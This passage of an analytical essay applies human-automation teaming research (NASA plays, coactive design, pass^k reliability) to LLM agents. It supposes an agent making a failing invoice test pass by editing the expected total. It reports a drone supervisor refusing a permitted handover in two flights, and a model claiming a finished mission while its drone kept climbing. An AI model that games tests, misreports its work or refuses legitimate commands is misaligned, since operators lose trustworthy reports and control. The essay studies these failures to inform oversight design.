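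Participants' average confidence that they had chosen suitable airports, on a scale from 1 to 9, was 7.83 with the features and 6.33 without them. The difference was statistically significant even with only six people. They also rated the planner's recommendations as more acceptable with the features (6.67 against 5.33), but that difference could easily be due to chance. All six preferred the full version, and one said that no dispatcher would be comfortable making a decision "without knowing why". They were still reluctant to let the planner decide for them.

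### The same order as a sentence

Suppose the operator instead has an LLM agent with access to the flight data, the weather reports and the link to the cockpit. He types, "Flight 482 has a very sick passenger. Get them on the ground near a good hospital." The NASA designers had to answer several questions before anyone could call their play, and the agent has to answer the same questions during the emergency with only this message to go on.

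| Question | Medical Emergency play | LLM agent with only the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Which matters more, a near airport or a near hospital? | Preset weights, which the operator can see and change | The agent chooses a trade-off and may not mention it |
| What other risks count? | The planner scores fuel, weather, terrain and other factors | The agent decides what to look up |
| May the machine act, or only advise? | It ranks airports; the operator sends the route to the pilot | "Get them on the ground" could mean either |
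| Who asks air traffic control for approval? | The pilot | Unstated |
| What else needs doing, and by whom? | A checklist assigns the tasks | The agent draws up the list |
| When is the job finished? | The operator decides how closely to keep following the flight | The agent may stop once it has sent the route, or carry on until landing |

A good human dispatcher could act on the same sentence from a colleague, because he has the backplane. An LLM has some of it too, and this is the biggest change since Miller wrote about common sense. Its training text contains a great deal about hospitals, airports and what people expect of each other in an emergency, so the model would probably check the weather without being told.

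The operator can also use the sentence to state needs that the play does not cover. If the passenger is a diver with decompression sickness, she may need a pressure chamber more than a trauma centre. The operator can add that to his message, but with the play he has to notice that its medical score measures something else and work around it.

### How often models guess right

Researchers can measure how much of the unstated part of a request a model supplies. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define underspecification as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), they compiled 20 requirements from published prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of mistakes, each of which at least one of three human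 annotators thought important. They then wrote prompts that each stated only ten of the 20. Scripts and a language model checked the answers against all 20, and the model's verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6 percent of the time.

On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percent less often when it was left out, but the effect varied widely. In 41.1 percent of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. At the other extreme, omitting a requirement cut the rate by 93.1 percent.

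The models did best with format, guessing 70.7 percent of the unstated requirements. Beginning with a short summary, for example, is good practice nearly everywhere, and developers probably train models to do it. The models did worst with requirements that apply only under some condition, such as warning a traveller about the weather, guessing 22.9 percent. This is a problem for the sick passenger on Flight 482 because most of what matters in an emergency is conditional, such as the weather at Cheyenne if it is bad or the fuel if it is low.

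The guesses were also unstable. A model's success at meeting a requirement varied more than twice as much across prompts that omitted it as across prompts that stated it, even though the prompts differed only in which requirements they listed. Replacing the model causes further changes. An operator who has watched an agent check the fuel ten times without being asked may reasonably conclude that it always does, but adding an unrelated instruction could make it stop.

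Yang and colleagues also found that models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7 percent of the time. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85 percent on average, missing about three, and a smaller model, Llama 3.3, met 79.7 percent, missing about four. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but the models overlooked others. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3 percent when the prompt included all 19 requirements.

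Developers are not good at choosing what to include, either. Models met 65.2 percent of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts without being told to. When Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the best subset of requirements to state, the resulting prompts were over 40 percent shorter and worked slightly better. But the search needs a list of all the requirements and a way to check each one, and drawing up that list is much of the work of writing a play.

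These experiments were limited to synthetic prompts and models from 2024 and early 2025, and no developers took part. The strongest model, o3-mini, guessed the most unstated requirements (44.7 percent), so newer models probably guess more. The tasks also produced text that someone could read before using it, whereas an agent that guesses wrong may send the route to the cockpit before anyone has read it.

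An agent can also ask for details missing from a request. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier research in which conversational systems responded to underspecified requests by hedging, refusing or asking for clarification. But a model must first notice that something is missing, and Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which models often failed to. Questions also take up operators' time when they can least spare it. The Airfield Denial play always requires the same four items, so its operator can have them ready.

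### Open language in front, fixed functions behind

COLA (Collaborative LLM-based Agents), Ludwig and colleagues' system that puts a language model between the operator and the drones' autopilots, combines the two approaches. The model may return only a list of commands from a library that engineers wrote beforehand, an error with a request for clarification, or a reply to a question. If the operator types "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue", the model returns one function call that sends the yellow drone back to its launch point and another that gives its waypoints 25 to 28 to the blue drone.

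COLA used GPT-4o. One agent, the Mission Supervisor, divided a search area among three drones, and each drone had its own agent that accepted commands, checked whether they were feasible and monitored the battery. In simulation, the agents often combined the functions they had to solve problems that their prompts did not cover, which suggests that a modest library can support more than its designers planned for.

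The live tests consisted of four flights, each with three drones and three safety pilots. An outside evaluation team observed the flights. A pilot launched each drone and handed it over in the air. A flight succeeded if the Supervisor took control when told to and distributed the plan, and the drones flew their routes and returned without a pilot's help.

- *Flight 1* went as intended except that one drone missed its last waypoint in the wind. Reaching that waypoint was supposed to trigger the return, so someone had to bring the drone back by manual override.
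- *Flight 2* failed at the handover. The Supervisor declined to take control and reported that safety conditions were not met. The developers suspected a discrepancy in the reported altitude and changed the code.
- *Flight 3* failed in the same way.
- *Flight 4* succeeded after the developers had refined the safety instructions in the prompt. During the flight the operator made an unplanned request for one drone to return early and another to take over its waypoints, and the agents carried it out.

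Ludwig and colleagues count flights 1 and 4 as successes, but only flight 4 fully meets their criteria because a drone in flight 1 did not return unaided. Four flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a fixed library can keep the model from inventing a command without ensuring that it uses an available one. In flights 2 and 3, the Supervisor refused to use the function for taking control, although it was available. The operator repeated the order, as people do when they cannot tell whether a refusal is final. Extensive simulation had not exposed the problem.

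The library protects against errors that the model can make when it writes its own flight code, an alternative that Crase and colleagues tested. In one of their simulations, the drone took off and kept climbing while the model reported that the drone had flown north and finished every stage of the mission. The models usually wrote working code after a few attempts, but a failed first attempt could destroy a real aircraft.

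The main tradeoff is that COLA can do fewer kinds of tasks. Crase's examples include a drone that follows 100 kilometres of coastline looking for sharks. A model that can write code and read camera images could at least attempt this the first time someone asks, but COLA's operator would probably have to wait for an engineer to add the functions.

With Playbook, an operator who selects "Airfield Denial" from a menu knows which play he has called, but with COLA he types a sentence and then has to find out which functions the model chose. COLA lets him open the exact prompt and the model's output, which helps observability, but Ludwig and colleagues admit that keeping his workload down under stress is an open problem. They recommend clearer confirmations and a second way of controlling the drones when the agent refuses.

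A program can check part of the translation for him. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn an order into a logical formula that specifies where a vehicle must and must not go, and by when. A filter then calculates whether the vehicle can physically satisfy each part of the formula. In one test, a school bus had to reach three stops between 8:30 and 9:00, but a road closure until 9:00 made one of them unreachable. GPT-4o labeled the mission feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave inconclusive answers. The filter rejected the mission in all three cases. Like Playbook's planner, the filter reports when a plan cannot work, but it tests each part separately and can miss a conflict between two demands that are each possible alone.

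The filter cannot detect whether the formula matches what the operator meant. The prompt required the bus to reach all three stops in any order, but Llama 4's formula required it to visit them from first to third. On a day with no road closure, that formula might well have passed the check, and the bus would have driven a longer route than the prompt required. The operator could catch this by looking at the planned route on a map before the bus leaves. For agents that write their own code, Crase and colleagues similarly propose running each new order in a simulator on the operator's laptop before sending it to the aircraft.

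## Dividing the work: interdependence tables and coding agents

The designers of NASA's Medical Emergency play divided its checklist between the operator and the automation in advance. An agent that draws up its own tasks doesn't fit a fixed division like this, but human factors researchers were already criticizing fixed function allocation at least twenty years before coding agents existed.

### The case against fixed allocation

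The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002) among critics who thought scales of automation lacked a scientific basis, focused on fixed allocation, and treated people and machines as interchangeable. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues explain in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that this last assumption is wrong because automating a subtask also creates new dependences between the machine and the people around it. If software takes over route planning from a navigator, she no longer has to plan, but she now has to check routes she did not choose and notice when the software is using an old map.

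Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, trace the ten-level scale of automation to a 1978 study of underwater robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. The original table covered "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole jobs done by teams. A machine's level then depends on how its task is defined, because any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough. A driverless car that can follow an empty road but cannot cope with traffic is semi-autonomous at driving but fully autonomous at following empty roads. The order of the levels is also doubtful. A machine that only offers options ranks below one that chooses, but if it filters the options and the person has no other way to learn about those it left out, it may already have made the important choice.

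According to the National Academies, David Kaber and Mica Endsley both defended the scales against critics in 2018, arguing that levels can change from moment to moment, that they give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, and that designers have to decide such things anyway. This is a fair defence of the scales as descriptions, because saying who is doing a task now does not commit anyone to keeping that arrangement.

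Engineers had also built systems in which the division of work changes during the job, often called adjustable autonomy. US fighter aircraft have a system that takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent, and the National Academies credit it with saving several lives. In other systems the operator makes the change. The few studies that compare the two approaches generally favour leaving the change to the operator, although a busy operator may not make it. Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett (2014) treated the timing of such changes as a separate design decision. In 2019 Emilie Roth and colleagues called for methods to help designers explore different ways of dividing the work and examine how people and machines depend on each other when something unexpected happens.

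So the field did not assume that allocation had to stay fixed. Johnson and colleagues argued in 2014 that even a flexible allocation misses what matters, because close collaborators often work on the same task together. Their alternative, coactive design, is the older literature's most detailed method for planning such work, which makes it a good one to try on an LLM agent.

### How coactive design works

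The method centres on an interdependence analysis table, which the designers fill in as follows:

1. *List the work.* They break the job into subtasks and write down the capacities that each one requires, such as sensing an object, making a decision or having enough battery.
2. *List the possible teams.* Each alternative has one performer, who does the subtask, and one or more supporters. The designers then swap the roles and consider the subtask again.
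3. *Rate everybody.* They give each member a colour for each capacity. The colours mean different things for performers and supporters.
4. *Look for useful relationships.* A member may lack a capacity that another has, or have it unreliably. Two members may also overlap, so that one can help without being needed.
5. *Derive the requirements.* For each relationship they want to support, they work out who must observe, predict or direct what.
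6. *Build something and check again.* A new display or automatic routine may upset a relationship elsewhere in the table.

| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

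Johnson and colleagues illustrate step 5 with a robot that Terry Fong described in 2001. The robot could drive around obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable, while a person looking at a picture of it usually could. That made the robot yellow as performer and the person a possible supporter. If the designer wants to use this help, the person has to see the obstacle (observability), the answer has to change what the robot does (directability), and the robot has to ask before it drives on (predictability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed the picture and a yes-or-no question. When nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

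### Picking up a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot through a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Their analysis of the first part included these four capacities, given here in words instead of colours:

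| Capacity | Robot | Operator | What the team built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Can easily, from video | A virtual hose that the operator drags onto the image of the real one |
| Keep its balance while stepping | Must do it | Can contribute little, because of the delay | A more reliable walking program |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | A virtual arm that turns red when the real arm cannot reach the position |
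| Verify the grasp | Cannot | Can, from a suitable angle | A 3D scene that the operator can view from any side |

The table saved work by showing the team what it could leave out. The team didn't write a program to recognise hoses, because the operator would always do it better. For positioning the hand, the team let either the operator or the robot try and gave each a way to help the other.

An attempt at full automation shows why the ratings mattered. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot play it back. The script kept failing because it did not stop for the operator to check the grasp, and the robot could not check it. The team then had the script pause at each step and display the next one. This helped, but when a step went wrong, the operator still had to abort and write a new script. Scripting became useful only when the operator could also change, repeat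 or skip a step.

In the competition, the operator used an average of ten scripts per run over the five hose runs. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. The operator paused to check them nine times per run and corrected them seven times. Eight of the 50 still failed, and the operator recovered each time by other means. The virtual arm handled 99 percent of arm commands and the old joint-by-joint controls handled the rest, but without the old controls the team would have failed three of the five runs.

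The team won with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. The result does not isolate the table's effect, since the 26 teams' software differed throughout, and Johnson and colleagues admit that a creative designer might have come up with the same displays without the table. The history of the scripts is better evidence for the method, because the team could see what each change repaired.

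### Repairing a failing test

A software test is a small program that checks whether another program gives the right answer. Suppose a shop's billing program has a test which expects a certain order to cost 10.80 with tax, and one morning the program returns 10.79. A developer tells an LLM agent, "The invoice test is failing. Fix it." The agent can read and edit the code and run commands. Before it starts, a designer could fill in the table this far:

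| Capacity | Agent | Developer | Can the designer complete it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test and read the error | Can do it | Can do it | Yes |
| Find the cause | Depends on the cause | May remember a change that explains it | The row, but not the ratings |
| Decide whether the program or the test is wrong | Can guess from the code, but nobody may have written the tax rule down | May know the rule, or whom to ask | The row, but not the ratings |
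| Make the change | Usually can, if only the code has to change | Can do it, more slowly | Partly |
| Check that nothing else broke | Can run the other tests | Can read through the changes | Only for behaviour that some test covers |
| Do whatever else the cause requires | Unknown | Unknown | No |

The last row is a placeholder for rows that nobody can write yet, because each possible cause of the failure brings its own subtasks, and finding the cause is part of the job. If the program rounds the tax on each item when it should round the total, the agent only has to change a line. If someone installed a new version of a third-party library that rounds differently, somebody has to decide whether going back to the old version is safe. If the tax rate changed at midnight, the program is right and the test is out of date.

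The ratings are hard to assign for a related reason. The robot team could rate hand positioning yellow because it had watched the same arm attempt much the same movement many times. An organisation could likewise give an agent 100 old failing tests and find that it repairs 80 of them. But if the test itself was wrong in most of the 20 failures, the average overstates the agent's ability when the test is wrong and understates it otherwise. The developer does not know which kind of case she has when she types the request. The agent may also attempt the same repair differently on another day, so one good run is weak grounds for rating a cell green.

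The robot could not verify its grasp, but the agent can run the test as often as needed. However, it can also make the test pass by changing the expected total to 10.79. If the tax rule isn't written down anywhere, the agent cannot distinguish this bad repair from a good one, so the table should list the developer as a supporter who must help.

Step 5 of the method still works if the designer attaches the requirements to kinds of action instead of steps. The developer needs to see whether the agent altered the test, to be able to count on it to stop before it touches anything outside the billing code, and to have a way to reject its changes and restore the old files. The designer can settle all of this before anyone knows why the total is a penny short. Restoring a file is also easier than getting a fallen humanoid robot back on its feet, though software loses this advantage once the agent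 has e-mailed a customer.

### What the older methods took for granted

Coactive design starts from a conventional task analysis and knowledge of the team members, their abilities and the situation they are likely to face. Johnson and colleagues expected the interdependence table to change. Their rating of the operator's ability to see the hose, for instance, was only true once they had built a video display. But they made these revisions during development, while the task stayed the same. DARPA kept the details of each run secret and varied the position of objects and the stiffness of the valve, but every team knew for months that there would be a hose, a spigot and a valve.

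The team had given the operator more controls than the expected job required, which helped in an accident its table had not listed. In one driving run, the car left the road and the jolt moved the robot out of position, so its automatic routine for engaging reverse failed. The operator could see what had happened and put the car into reverse another way. Giving the operator extra controls is a sensible policy for LLM agents too.

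Researchers also knew that they often could not fill in the competence cells. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that Fitts already saw the need for a research programme to supply the data when he drew up his lists in 1951. In 1985, Harold Price was still complaining that allocation methods assumed designers had data for predicting human performance under the conditions of a new design. The cells he was concerned about were in the human column. An LLM agent is much easier to test than a person because it can attempt a thousand repairs overnight, but the next fault may have a cause that none of the earlier ones had.

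Bradshaw and colleagues came close to describing this difficulty in 2013. They warned that a machine's capabilities usually hold only for fixed tasks and goals, and that software that works very well within those limits may fail badly when the context changes. They cautioned designers against calling such a machine autonomous, but did not offer a way to plan for a machine whose tasks are open from the start.

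The older methods still needed a list of functions before the work began, even if the allocation could change afterwards. Guidance for LLM agents often keeps this requirement. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recognises that such agents interpret instructions more flexibly than deterministic systems do, and concludes that designers should therefore define the agent's role and profile its capabilities even more thoroughly at the outset. This is good advice for the task in the first row of the invoice table, but it is impossible to follow for the task in the last row.

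### Plans, approvals and interruptions

One response is to write the list with the user at the start of each job. Microsoft Research's Magentic-UI (2025), an open-source prototype for work on the web and with files, does this. The agent proposes a step-by-step plan, and the user can edit, add or delete steps before accepting it. While the agent works, the user can interrupt it or take over the browser and later hand it back. The agent also asks for approval before actions that may be hard to undo, and users can have it ask more often.

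In coactive design terms, the user and the agent fill in the task column together, for this job only. The user may know something that belongs there, such as that the tax rate changed last night. But a plan for the invoice test would probably read "run the test, find the cause, fix it, run the test again", which is hardly more specific than the request. The user can add little until the agent has learned more about the failure, so being able to revise the plan halfway through is more useful than being able to approve it at the start.

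Microsoft tested the value of occasional help on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning. Working alone, the agent answered about 30 percent correctly. When it could ask a simulated user, played by another language model with extra information about the task, it answered about 52 percent correctly and asked for help in only about a tenth of the tasks. This suggests that occasional help can improve accuracy substantially if it comes at the right moment. A real user, however, may not know the answer and may be unavailable when the agent asks.

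In the most common arrangement, which is simpler, the agent asks before each significant action until the user tells it to stop asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

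A change in how experienced users supervise would explain these findings. Someone who is asked to approve every action can prevent a mistake by declining it. Once she has switched the prompts off, she has to interrupt the agent to stop a mistake, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if she were no more watchful. About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is the kind of support that the invoice table can't assign in advance.

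On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. Johnson and colleagues would see a similarity to Fong's robot, although the robot's designer knew which question it would need to ask. Counting Claude Code's questions cannot show whether it asks when it most needs help.

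The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Someone supervising a 45-second turn can wait and read the result, but hardly anyone will watch a screen for 45 minutes.

Anthropic's figures come from its own product, and it has a commercial interest in showing that customers supervise the product well. Its researchers had a language model classify much of the activity because they could not read it all. The comparison by experience also has a selection problem, because people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to continue, and they may have been more trusting, or better programmers, from the beginning. The experienced users did not step in during about 91 percent of turns, but the figures don't show whether they were reading every line or not watching at all.

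The National Academies describe an "automation conundrum", in which people overseeing automation become less likely to notice trouble and take over as it becomes more extensive and reliable. They add that automation frees people for other tasks, which then draw their attention away from it. A coding agent that can only be set to ask about everything or nothing makes this worse, because a user tired of approving harmless file searches will also overlook a request to change a test. Sorting prompts by kind of action would let her skip the searches and still review the test change.

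### Can past performance fill the table?

The other possible remedy is to fill in the competence cells from data. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes to do this with records from Chatbot Arena, a website where people give two language models the same prompt and vote for the better answer. A program first sorts the prompts by meaning into 30 clusters, which serve as task types. For each model *m* and task type *c*, it then calculates a win rate:

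*w*(*m*, *c*) = comparisons of type *c* that *m* won / comparisons of type *c* that *m* took part in

It also calculates a tie rate for each type, *d*(*c*), which is the share of all that type's comparisons that ended in a tie. If a model won 120 of its 200 debugging comparisons, its win rate for debugging is 0.6. If 250 of the 1,000 debugging comparisons across all models were ties, the tie rate is 0.25.

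When a request arrives, the system shows the user which type it has assigned and lets her correct it. The system then gives the job to the model with the highest win rate for that type. If the tie rate is above a chosen threshold, the system takes precautions, such as asking a clarifying question or having the second-best model check the work. It shows the user the reason for its choice and keeps a log.

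This is a useful revision of the interdependence table. The rows come from requests people have made, so designers don't have to foresee them, and a user can challenge the row the system has assigned to her request. Anyone can update the numbers in the cells as new comparisons come in.

There is little evidence that the numbers help, though. Gu tried to predict the result of each comparison from the two models' identities and the difference between their answers. Adding the task type raised accuracy from 54.1 to 54.8 percent. In a second test, which predicted the difficulty of a prompt on a scale from 1 to 10, adding the task type reduced the mean squared error from 2.567 to 2.463, which lowered the typical error from about 1.60 to 1.57 points. The first test also used the models' finished answers, which nobody has when delegating, and no users tried the system.

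A deeper problem is that a win rate shows which answer people preferred, and both answers may have been wrong. A tie may mean that the task is risky, as Gu's precautions assume, or so easy that both models got it right. All the prompts were single questions, whereas a repair may take an agent dozens of actions. Because the table has no column for the person, it can help a developer choose between two models but cannot show that she should do the job herself.

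The invoice request would also fall into the same cluster whatever was wrong with the total, so its cell would hold the same unhelpful average as before. An organisation could do better by recording the cause of each failure, whether a developer accepted the agent's repair, and whether the repair was still in place a month later. After a year, it might know that its agent handles rounding errors well but often misjudges outdated tests. The developer could use this only once someone had found out which of the two problems she had. The agent would therefore have to stop after the diagnosis, report the cause, and let her decide who does the rest.

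## Running the same task repeatedly: what remains predictable

Suppose the developer gives her agent the same failing invoice test on Monday and Tuesday, with the same code and request. On Monday the agent corrects the rounding, but on Tuesday it changes the expected total in the test. A record of accepted repairs would put its success rate on this fault at 50 percent, but she couldn't use that rate to predict what the agent will do on Wednesday.

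An agent can vary from run to run and still be easy to plan around, even if, like this one, it seems to fail Klein and colleagues' requirement that partners in joint activity be mutually predictable. How easy it is to plan around depends on what varies and on whether the developer can recognise the tasks on which it fails.

### Where the variation comes from

*Token sampling* is the most familiar source. The program draws each token at random unless someone sets the temperature to zero.

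*Numerical differences* persist even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces them to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

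A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Heavier traffic makes batches bigger, which can shift the tokens' scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one scores higher.

In a test described by the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), Thinking Machines sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for roughly the first hundred tokens. The company also showed how to remove this variation by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, which slows it somewhat.

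Small early differences can grow over a long run because the model chooses each step based on the record of earlier ones. An agent repairing a program may write many thousands of tokens. Suppose a repair takes 50 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of a mistake that would spoil the result if left uncorrected. With no corrections, only about 60 percent of runs would succeed. If the agent noticed and corrected half of the mistakes, about 78 percent would.

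### Determinism is not predictability

A human partner needs to anticipate only the behaviour she plans around, so the system does not have to be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. A casino cannot predict where the roulette ball will land next, but it can predict fairly accurately what the table will earn in a year. Even a deterministic program can surprise someone who gives it an input nobody has tried.

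Determinism also depends on what counts as the input. Thinking Machines points out that a model server can be deterministic in that the same set of requests always produces the same set of answers. But a customer sees only her own request, so she sees the answers to the same request vary for no visible reason.

If an organisation fixed the order of additions and set the temperature to zero, its developers could replay a bad run exactly and look for the cause. That would help, but in normal work they would seldom send exactly the same request twice. Tomorrow's invoice test will have a new date and new log entries, and another developer will describe the fault differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of one customer writing "cancel my subscription" and another writing "end my plan". They found that many models are still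 sensitive to such rewordings, although the newest ones generally do somewhat better.

A team therefore needs to know how often the agent succeeds when someone repeats the task with the small differences that arise in ordinary use.

### Two agents that succeed 60 percent of the time

Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If there are *T* tasks and the agent's chance of success at task *t* is *p*ₜ, then

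pass^k = (1/*T*) Σₜ *p*ₜᵏ

With *k* = 1, this is the average success rate. For higher *k*, it also depends on how the successes are spread across the tasks.

An erratic agent and a specialist can both average 60 percent success on the same set of tasks. The erratic agent has a 0.6 chance of success at every task, while the specialist always succeeds at 60 percent of the tasks and always fails at the rest.

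| | Erratic agent | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate (pass^1) | 60% | 60% |
| All eight attempts succeed (pass^8) | 0.6⁸, or about 1.7% | 60% |
| At least one of eight attempts succeeds | about 99.9% | 60% |

After giving the specialist each kind of task a few times, a person knows which kinds it can do. She hands those over and does the rest herself, so out of 100 jobs she does 40 and doesn't need to check the other 60. She can't use the erratic agent's record to choose which tasks to hand over, because even if it has succeeded at a task five times in a row, its chance on the sixth attempt is still 0.6. She has to check all 100 results and will find about 40 bad ones.

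The erratic agent can be more useful if results are easy to check and a failed attempt does no harm. If a reliable test immediately shows whether a repair worked, the developer can let the agent try until it succeeds, which takes fewer than two attempts on average. The specialist would keep failing at the same 40 percent of tasks however often it tried. But an agent that sends refunds to customers cannot rely on retries, because the money has already left the account by the time anyone sees the mistake.

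The specialist's partner also needs some way to tell which tasks the specialist handles well. An agent that always repairs rounding errors and always mishandles outdated tests will look erratic to a developer who sees only that the invoice total is a penny short and can't tell which problem is behind it.

In practice nobody knows *p*ₜ, so researchers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

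C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. For example, with eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 3, there are 120 possible groups, and 56 of them contain no failure. The estimate is 56/120, or about 47 percent. Simply cubing the observed rate of 0.8 gives 51 percent, and on average this shortcut overstates an agent's reliability.

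### Eight customers with the same request

The measure comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent can read a written policy, look things up in a shop's or airline's database, and change the records with a fixed set of tools. A second language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions about who she is and what she wants. The researchers wrote each task to have only one correct final database state. A run succeeds if the agent leaves the database in that state and gives the customer the information she needs.

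The best agent, built on GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2 percent of attempts at the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at a task in all eight attempts, was below 25 percent. With the same average, pass^8 would have been about 2 percent if the agent had been equally likely to succeed at every task, and 61 percent if it had always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the rest. The agent therefore got some tasks right nearly every time and many others only some of the time.

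The agent ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at temperature one, so the customer's wording changed from run to run while the agent's token sampling was off. Here, pass^8 therefore partly measured how well the agent copes with eight customers who want the same thing but say it differently. This makes it more useful to a team than a score based on identical requests. The synthetic drone pilot likewise did much worse with people than with scripted partners.

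In one of the failures, an early choice settled the outcome. A customer wanted to exchange two items from an order. The policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent should have included both items in a single exchange. Instead, it exchanged one item straight away and could not then exchange the other.

Reading an agent's policy may not be enough for a colleague to predict what it will do. Yao and colleagues tested how much the policy mattered by removing it from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks fell by only 4.4 percentage points, so most of its successes there probably came from common sense about how shops work. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, it fell by 22.4 points. Klein and colleagues had expected explicit policies to make an agent predictable in the actions they cover, but they had in mind limits that a program enforces.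 An LLM agent may overlook a written rule unless a developer also builds it into the tools, as τ-bench did for some rules but not others.

### Has consistency improved as fast as accuracy?

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones solve many more of these tasks. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether models have also become more consistent. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were the 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, the general assistant benchmark that Microsoft used for Magentic-UI, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.

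Their 12 measures fall into four groups:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- *Robustness* is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a database changes its format, or someone rewords the request.
- *Predictability*, in a narrower sense than in human-autonomy teaming, is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
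- *Safety* is how often the agent breaks its rules and how much harm follows.

Over 24 months, overall reliability (an average of the first three groups) improved only slightly, while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low across all the models, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs.

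The formula for outcome consistency suggests another reason for the flat trend. Each task's score is (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the observed success rate. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a weak model that always fails a hard task scores higher than a better model that succeeds four times in five. The flat trend may partly reflect tasks that models used to fail every time and now solve most of the time. That change would help people who can check the results, but would be less helpful to someone who had learned not to delegate those tasks. Pass^k avoids this problem because a task that the agent always fails adds nothing to the score.

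Faulty tasks can also make an agent look consistent. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors, such as a wrong answer key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If the key is wrong, an agent that gives the right answer every time is marked as failing every time, which counts as consistent behavior. Accuracy was clearly higher on the corrected set than on the full set, but consistency was not reliably higher.

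The evidence has other limits. Twenty-six tasks and five runs per task are few, and the researchers tried only one arrangement of tools and instructions on each benchmark. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so agents that run at higher settings may be less consistent than these results suggest. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, ran at their default temperatures because users can't change them.

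Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that consistency will come with better models, since an agent that is always right is always consistent. They agree that this holds for a perfect agent but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their reply is right for now, although it is weaker for narrow jobs in which an agent already succeeds nearly every time.

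Their most relevant finding for teams is that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. The order hardly matters to a developer who reads only the finished repair, but someone editing the same files at the same time needs to know whether the agent will change the code before or after running the tests. The drone crews had a similar difficulty with their software pilot, which asked reasonable questions at the wrong moments.

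The amount of work also varied, especially on GAIA. A manager who does not know whether a job will cost a few cents or several dollars, or take one minute or thirty, has trouble scheduling other people's work around it, even if the answer is right.

### Half the time, or four times in five

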